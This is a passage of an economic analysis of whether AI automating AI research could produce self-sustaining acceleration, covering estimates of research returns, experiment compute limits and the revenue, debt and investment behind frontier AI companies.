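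The return to research effort is low in most of the economy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25, so research effort has had to grow three or four times as fast as productivity. The return is higher in software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it helps. Using the number of tests to measure effort, Epoch AI estimated a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

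For AI itself, Ho and Whitfill covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the pair's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large enough that values below 1 remain possible. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers in each field, and they had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. Counting papers by field also misses ideas that cross between fields. For instance, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to computer vision.

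They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models grew threefold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Weighting the inputs by their budget shares gives

growth in effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

return to research = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

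The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Ho's best guess in 2026, the return would be 2.0. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the return would be 0.80. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes the 2.5-fold figure, which is for pre-training at frontier scale, from Gundlach and colleagues.

Measuring effort at a single company may underestimate the return on that effort. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where the number of researchers and the supply of compute have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. If so, the total effort behind OpenAI's progress has grown more slowly than its own effort. But outside ideas may be worth little to OpenAI if nobody has tested them at frontier scale.

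All of these estimates of returns assume that staff and compute grow together. Ho and Whitfill point out that if compute stays fixed and the exponent on staff is only a third, every estimate falls to a third of its value, so even 1.9 becomes about 0.6.

### Counting the researchers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew about two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2025. Research teams may have grown at a different rate. A company that starts selling to businesses hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so its total headcount can double while its research team grows by half. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts, from the financial database PitchBook, don't separate researchers from other staff, so they had to assume that the share of researchers stayed constant.

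A moderate error in the estimate of staff growth would change the conclusion. If OpenAI's research staff grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, the return in the calculation above would rise from 0.96 to about 1.1. Even an accurate count of researchers would treat a new graduate and the inventor of a successful method as equal, although companies pay them very differently.

### Whether larger models need larger experiments

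Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how small an informative trial can be. Suppose a trial has to use at least a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year and a company's research compute grows fourfold, the number of trials the company can run falls by a fifth each year. But if researchers learn within a year to draw the same conclusions from trials half that size, relative to the frontier, the number rises by 60 percent that year.

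The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Scaling laws let developers predict the loss of a large model from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve such predictions. But the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, so a small trial would have understated it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) examined whether algorithms alone could bring rapid advances and found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

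The record of discoveries weakly supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most companies, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to look for efficient methods, however, and DeepSeek has found several. OpenAI and Google could also afford the most sought-after researchers, so their success doesn't show whether compute or talent was responsible.

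After GPT-4, OpenAI's total computing capacity grew much faster than the computing used in its final training runs, so its researchers could probably run many more experiments near the size of a released model. Progress was also faster in those years, as one would expect if a shortage of such experiments had been limiting it. But reasoning methods arrived at the same time and could account for much of the faster progress.

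As a cleaner test, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest checking how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones. Doing this check at the frontier would take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

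## AI systems as contributors to AI research

A frontier company can expand its research without hiring anyone by giving some of the work to its own models. They write and debug code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If this speeds up research, the company gets its next model sooner, and that model can do more of the work on the one after it. This cycle can be fast because it runs through software, so a company can use a new model for research almost as soon as training ends, without waiting for a new data center.

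### Feedback and self-sustaining acceleration

The usual name for this loop is "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term for very different things. In the loosest sense, it applies to almost any technology, since engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. In the strictest sense, AI systems would build their successors with no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight coauthors published in September 2026, focuses on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities would grow faster and faster even if nobody added researchers, chips or any other outside input.

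A feedback loop in AI research can be powerful without sustaining itself. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software efficiency leads, through better models and more research, to a further gain of 0.5 percent, which leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on. The total approaches 2 percent, double the initial gain, but the company still needs new staff or chips to start the loop again. If each 1 percent gain instead leads to a further 1.1 percent, the gains grow with each round without added staff or chips.

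AI systems that can design better AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion, but this isn't certain, because improvements get harder to find. Even a fully automated research department would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than its ability to find them. The statistician I. J. Good was more confident in 1965, when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

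### The condition and its three factors

Cunningham and colleagues show that the acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

One analysis sets the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort grew at about the same rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that software efficiency grew about threefold a year, and staff numbers and the supply of chips suggest that research effort grew about as fast.

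The response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the best measured of the three. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 0.065 points for each 1 percent of extra compute. They assume that an increase in software efficiency raises the index as much as an equal percentage increase in compute.

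The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores one point higher. Almost no direct evidence exists on this, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1, so response > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

With a return to research of 1, progress speeds up if each point on the index adds more than 15 percent to research effort. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, so at 15 percent per point, effort rises by about 1 percent. That is just enough to find the next 1 percent gain at the same pace as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if switching to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

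Cunningham and colleagues guess the real figure by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work on a programmer's files, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported, in a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent a point. Multiplying the three factors then gives a little under 0.6, which would be a strong feedback loop but not a self-sustaining one.

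### How easily the answer changes

The 9 percent figure is an unreliable average because the survey and the 16-point difference come from different models, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also expect the response to be rising. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought the entire fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 4^(1/8) = 1.19, or 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

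A bigger problem is that the survey asked about staff productivity, while the formula uses total research effort, which also depends on chips. Anthropic has estimated that AI assistance would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it does now before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses in its critique *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making staff five times as fast would be enough. If the fourfold gain is real, Anthropic's estimate implies about 2 percent more research effort per point and Redwood's about 4 percent, both far below 15.

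The rate of software progress matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. This table shows the formula's results for different growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues calculated only the 3× and 3× row; the other rows are new calculations that use their formula and keep the 6.5 unchanged.

| Software efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Is 9 percent enough? |
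|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3× | 3× | 1 | 15% | No |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |
| 10× | 10× | 1 | 15% | No |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, and nothing else changes, the condition already holds. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. How much this adds to total effort depends on the initial share, which OpenAI did not disclose.

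The index provides a rough check on the tenfold rate. With a response of 6.5, threefold annual growth in efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points a year, and tenfold growth adds about 15. Frontier models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so software would account for the entire gain at the tenfold rate and half of it at the threefold rate. Software could account for nearly all of the gain, since the best models of those years often used little more training compute than their predecessors. But researchers can't tell whether the loop sustains itself until they establish how much of recent progress came from software.

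### What companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most about AI's part in its own research. Chan and colleagues report the company's September 2026 estimate that the share of research and development work led by Claude, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

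Claude's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74 percent, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because checking Claude's work takes time. Anthropic judged in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

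Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, mostly because AI helped human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

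Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contributions to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability but attributed it to reasoning models. After Anthropic's Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company might just have caught up with competitors or made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up it measured, so its estimate is the best public evidence that AI's contributions to research are speeding up progress at Anthropic.

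By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, although AI had automated some components, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

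Yet in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. In this loose sense of the term, AI can take part in every step while people still set the pace, so the remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. Something may also have changed in the intervening weeks, but Kavukcuoglu gave no figures with the remark.

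Controlled experiments would be better evidence than any of this, but the available ones were done with open-source programmers, not AI researchers. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain may be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. It also warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. This is another reason to doubt the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

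### Compute and data as bottlenecks

If AI systems took over all of the research, the three-factor condition would reduce to a return to research above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of that return (1.2 to 1.9), the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the return stays at that level and that nothing else slows progress.

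The need to run experiments is the most likely obstacle to an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at running costs similar to today's, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would need some of the same chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

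Better predictions from small trials would ease this limit. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the best-known algorithms may work mainly at large scale because researchers expected ever larger budgets and looked for ideas to suit them. If a company's supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers might look for ideas that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible but speculative, and such ideas may be scarcer.

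Extra AI labor may also run into diminishing returns sooner than extra human labor. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labor. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Manish Shetty liken such agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the higher ones. The result comes from a single run on one small problem, and a better model might find the harder improvements.

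A lack of data could hold back the loop even if algorithms improved quickly. Human-written text may run short, and Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. AI research has an advantage here because an agent can produce its own training data by changing a training program, running it and checking whether the result improved. In biology, a laboratory result may take weeks and may be noisy. AI systems could also help build reinforcement learning environments.

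### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The objection with the longest history in economics is that the work nobody has automated limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes three quarters of a project instantaneous and the last quarter takes as long as before, the whole project goes only four times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Some steps also take time no matter who does them. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more.

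Tadepalli replies that some tasks can stay human forever without stopping the acceleration, as long as those tasks' share of the work shrinks fast enough. In this model, research requires many different tasks, and AI must become capable of more of them while each chip also produces more work on the tasks AI already does. If only the work per chip improves, automated work needs almost no chip time, but human work limits the pace of the whole project. If only the range of tasks grows, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra labor.

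Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli calculates a return of 1.07 for work per chip by dividing the natural logarithm of the growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the natural logarithm of the growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold).

The range of tasks is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR had professionals complete, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting return is 3.45, so the range of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, while work per chip is right at the threshold.

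Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and mostly historical. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the growth of efficiency. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues built their model quite differently, but their threshold is also sensitive to efficiency growth.

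The figure of 3.45 is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. METR chose tasks that it could time and score, but the tasks that slow real research may be longer and vaguer, such as deciding which project to abandon. Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks could eventually help. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, though the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgment. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it answers the objection about human tasks but not the one about chips.

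AI may be starting to do some of the less clearly defined work in research. In one comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Those were single decisions, though, and running a research program means making a long series of decisions and dealing with their consequences.

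### Acceleration in narrow skills

The loop might also speed up only part of AI development. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by 49.5 percent, and making that process even cheaper saves almost nothing more. Other improvements have a ceiling. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its peak speed, better engineering can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the gains run out in the areas where AI helps most.

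The resulting models could also have uneven abilities. To keep the loop going, AI needs only the skills that help it find better algorithms, mostly ones whose results a computer can check, such as writing fast code. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call the ones that matter for most paid work broad. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while AI's ability to run a business or treat patients improved at the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this, since the doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, but it can't show whether progress on other tasks has lagged.

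The gains might still spread to other fields, because a system used only to raise benchmark scores could find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in medicine or management as much as in programming. Without such a discovery, a company's models could improve very quickly at AI research but not much faster than before at the work its customers pay for, so the acceleration would do little to finance more chips.

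## Revenue, investors and the budgets of AI companies

AI companies pay for chips, data and staff with money from customers, shareholders and lenders. All three tend to offer more after a model improves. Customers find new uses for it, shareholders raise their forecasts of future sales, and lenders worry less about getting their money back. The company spends the extra money on its next model, which creates an economic feedback loop that works even if AI contributes nothing to research.

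### How strong the loop has to be

In its simplest form, the loop has three links: training compute raises capability, capability raises revenue, and revenue buys more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the condition under which such a loop accelerates progress without outside help. If spending on new compute rises in proportion to revenue, the condition is

response of revenue to capability × response of capability to compute > 1

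A company with 1 percent more chips has to buy 1 percent more new chips to keep growing at the same rate. If the extra chips produce a better model that brings in 1.2 percent more revenue, the company can buy more than that, and its growth speeds up. If revenue rises by only 0.8 percent, growth slows unless outside funding makes up the difference.

The full condition also includes the data that a larger business generates and the chips that revenue buys for experiments and for running AI assistants. It requires five new elasticities, including how strongly revenue responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues did not quantify the condition, and they expected the economic loop to be slower than the one in which AI does the research.

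In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, investment buys compute and research, the resulting AI systems take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. One imaginary planner makes all the decisions to maximize people's consumption over time, so the model can't show why one company gets funding and another doesn't. It also leaves out data shortages.

### Customers, opportunities and expectations

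There are three common accounts of what starts this loop. According to the demand account, customers want more AI than companies can supply, so companies buy chips to meet the orders. If this is right, budgets should follow sales, and most new compute should go to serving customers. News reports on OpenAI's growth usually start from demand. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to the company's newer models and its products for businesses.

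According to the opportunity account, companies spend once researchers have a dependable way to turn money into capability, such as a scaling law, because they then know roughly what they will get. If so, spending should jump after a technical discovery, even if there are few customers yet, and stall when extra compute stops helping. The basic version of *GATE* works this way because its planner knows in advance how many tasks each amount of compute will automate.

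According to the expectations account, founders and investors are paying for very large future profits, or for AI that can do most human work. If so, budgets should be far larger than current sales justify and should change with people's forecasts. They could also collapse after a change of mood, even while the models kept improving. Analysts who value AI companies by their projected 2030 revenue rely on this account. So do people who call AI a bubble, although they think the expectations are wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is AI that improves itself. An optional part of *GATE* makes investors uncertain about what compute will achieve and lets them learn from results. Its designers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment.

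### Sales and research spending

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies allows a first test. The last column divides research compute by revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute for serving customers | Research compute | Total expenses | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $9.7 billion | $0.91 |
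| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | $314 million | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | $312 million | $6.78 |

Revenue from customers could not have covered this research. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion left, or 44 percent of its research compute bill, before paying any staff. MiniMax and Z.ai had enough left to cover about a tenth of theirs. The Anthropic figures are projections from late in the year and may be somewhat off, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

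EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure. Most of that compute still went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So customers could now pay for the research, as the demand account requires, but Anthropic was not buying chips mainly to serve them.

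OpenAI still depends on investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that adjusted costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The total loss therefore grew, even though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

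金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out that the adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company stock. With stock pay included, revenue covered about 43 percent of costs. For all of 2025, the share was about 38 percent, based on audited figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors repeats from press reports. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter, and its spending rose almost as fast.

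Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. Its revenue figure isn't quite comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of its partner sales.

The largest sums come from companies that own data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That is about 28 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter pace, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The $3 trillion is also not a budget for frontier models alone, since Epoch AI estimates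 that most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Adding it to what AI companies have promised to spend can count the same money twice, because a data center that Anthropic rents from one of the five can appear in both totals.

Timing is probably the best evidence against a pure demand account. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue (the latest month's sales times 12) was below $9 billion. That figure had passed $47 billion by May 2026, but the company made its plans before that growth. The timing doesn't help distinguish between the other two accounts, since a company would build ahead of its sales whether it trusted a scaling law or hoped for human-level AI. Anthropic may also have built because a competitor was building.

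Usage limits are ambiguous evidence of demand for AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, while a $20 monthly subscription still brings in only $20. A company may therefore ration its service because it loses money on its heaviest users or because it is short of chips, and only a shortage of chips is a reason to build more data centers.

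### How lenders finance the chips

Few AI companies can pay for a large data center out of profits, so even a company with a good idea and eager customers may have to stop if it can't raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined this possibility using Anthropic's $50 billion plan. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders agreed to in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

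The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic isn't the borrower. The arrangement works like this:

1. Investment funds and banks lend to a company that exists only for this deal. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
2. That company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
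4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Lenders charged 5.75 percent on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom protects and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom's protection is worth somewhat less than that, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. The unprotected debt is more informative, because those lenders could rely only on Anthropic's payments and some used chips.

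Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. Local developers borrow money to build them, Fluidstack rents the finished buildings, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google has agreed to absorb part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders at one of the sites, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75 percent interest, which may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

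Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term. The case supports this for a $50 billion deal, but a much larger build-out would strain suppliers far more. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If Broadcom promised $29 billion per gigawatt, as it did in this deal, its promises would total about $580 billion. The true figure would be lower, because Broadcom's exposure shrinks as the AI companies pay their leases, and lenders may demand less protection after a few deals work. But somebody has to bear the risk, and few suppliers are rich enough to do so on that scale. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the private credit behind Anthropic's chips at $71 billion in two months and notes that this borrowing also depends on Broadcom.

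The Information argues the opposite, that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of demand for 156 gigawatts by 2030. It adds that the total investment could approach $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out chips and have to raise most of the money to buy them, so they would notice a shortage of capital long before Google did. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI's view fits late 2026 better. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, which suggests that buyers had not run out of money.

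That could change within a few years. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $9 trillion, more than a quarter of US annual GDP. Investors could supply that much only by taking money away from most other things they finance.

### Whether investment has outrun returns

The headline of Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives the simplest argument that companies have overspent, which is that Anthropic must pay for its computing but its customers can leave whenever they like. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

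At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and the next year's commitments would use all of it. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. Revenue would have to rise by about 70 percent just to cover them, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses.

A company in this position has to guess its sales well in advance. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound, making the range of possibilities one to two years ahead "really, really wide" (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The company has to turn customers away if it buys too little compute and could go bankrupt if it buys too much.

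Revenue growth has already slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, and lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

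Some of the evidence for a bubble is weaker. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) cites the annualized revenue figure that OpenAI gave investors in October, which was $20 billion lower than the one from a month before. The difference reflects a change in accounting rather than $20 billion in lost sales. The earlier figure had counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

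The counterargument is that revenue has grown fast enough to make earlier bets look cautious. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times as high as a year before. Even at the slower third-quarter growth rate, it would be almost five times as high after another year. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Reaching that from the current level would take growth of about 50 to 60 percent a year, only a little more than Anthropic's growth in the last quarter alone.

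Anthropic's latest loss also looks less worrying in detail. The company blames it mainly on compute rented under short-term contracts, which costs far more than compute under its long-term ones, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program. Excluding stock pay and the donation charges, it made a profit of 15 percent of revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion. So far, Anthropic has used investors' money mostly to back its commitments, while OpenAI uses it to pay about half of its bills.

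Investors seem convinced that AI companies will earn them a return, although the prices they pay show only that they expect one. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

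The argument that investment has outrun returns is therefore strong for OpenAI at present and fairly weak for Anthropic. For both companies, the counterargument depends on rapid growth continuing for years. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its revenue may not "continue to grow at all". Although companies have to include such warnings, nobody has good evidence against this one.

### How much money a better model brings in

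To predict how long the economic loop can run, researchers would need to know how much a given gain in capability adds to a company's budget. Training compute that is 1 percent larger adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the loop would sustain itself if each point brought in about 15 percent more revenue.

The past year's revenue gives a rough estimate of how much revenue grows with each point of capability, assuming that each company's models kept up with the frontier's 14 points a year and that capability caused all the growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or about 20 percent per point. OpenAI's roughly tripled, or about 8 percent per point. The figure for the two companies combined is about 13 percent. At these rates, money alone would be enough to accelerate progress at Anthropic, far from enough at OpenAI, and nearly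 enough for the two combined.

Capability surely did not cause all the growth. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's good quarter to new models, but also to aggressive price cuts and more effort on AI agents. Both companies hired salespeople, and businesses can take months to adopt a model that is already available. Some of Anthropic's new customers may have switched from OpenAI, which would not increase what the industry can spend. These factors suggest that revenue responds less to capability than the figures imply, but some of the revenue from the latest models has yet to arrive.

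Even a good estimate for revenue would explain only part of an AI company's budget, because investors also fund it. They can put tens of billions of dollars into a company whose new model impresses them before the model has earned anything, and they can stop investing if a model disappoints them, even while sales are still rising. Nobody has estimated how strongly investment responds to capability, and doing so would be hard because share prices already reflect the progress that investors expect. If a new model is as good as they expected, the price may not move, even though the company could not have raised the money without that model.

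### What customers get for their money

In the long run, revenue depends on whether AI helps customers produce more, and the evidence on that is weak. Cunningham and colleagues list the effect of AI capability on economic output among the quantities researchers still have to estimate. *GATE* calculates this effect from assumptions about which tasks AI can take over, so it isn't evidence that firms have benefited. The best experiments, METR's, cover only individual programmers and had mixed results. A programmer who finishes sooner also may not raise the company's output if the code then waits a week for review.

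Customers' spending is indirect evidence that they benefit. According to MarketWatch, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text the models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can easily cut back if a tool disappoints them, and in the third quarter of 2026 they used more. But many firms are still trying AI out, often with dedicated budgets, and may keep paying for a year or two before they check whether it has saved them anything.

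## Rivalry between companies and between states

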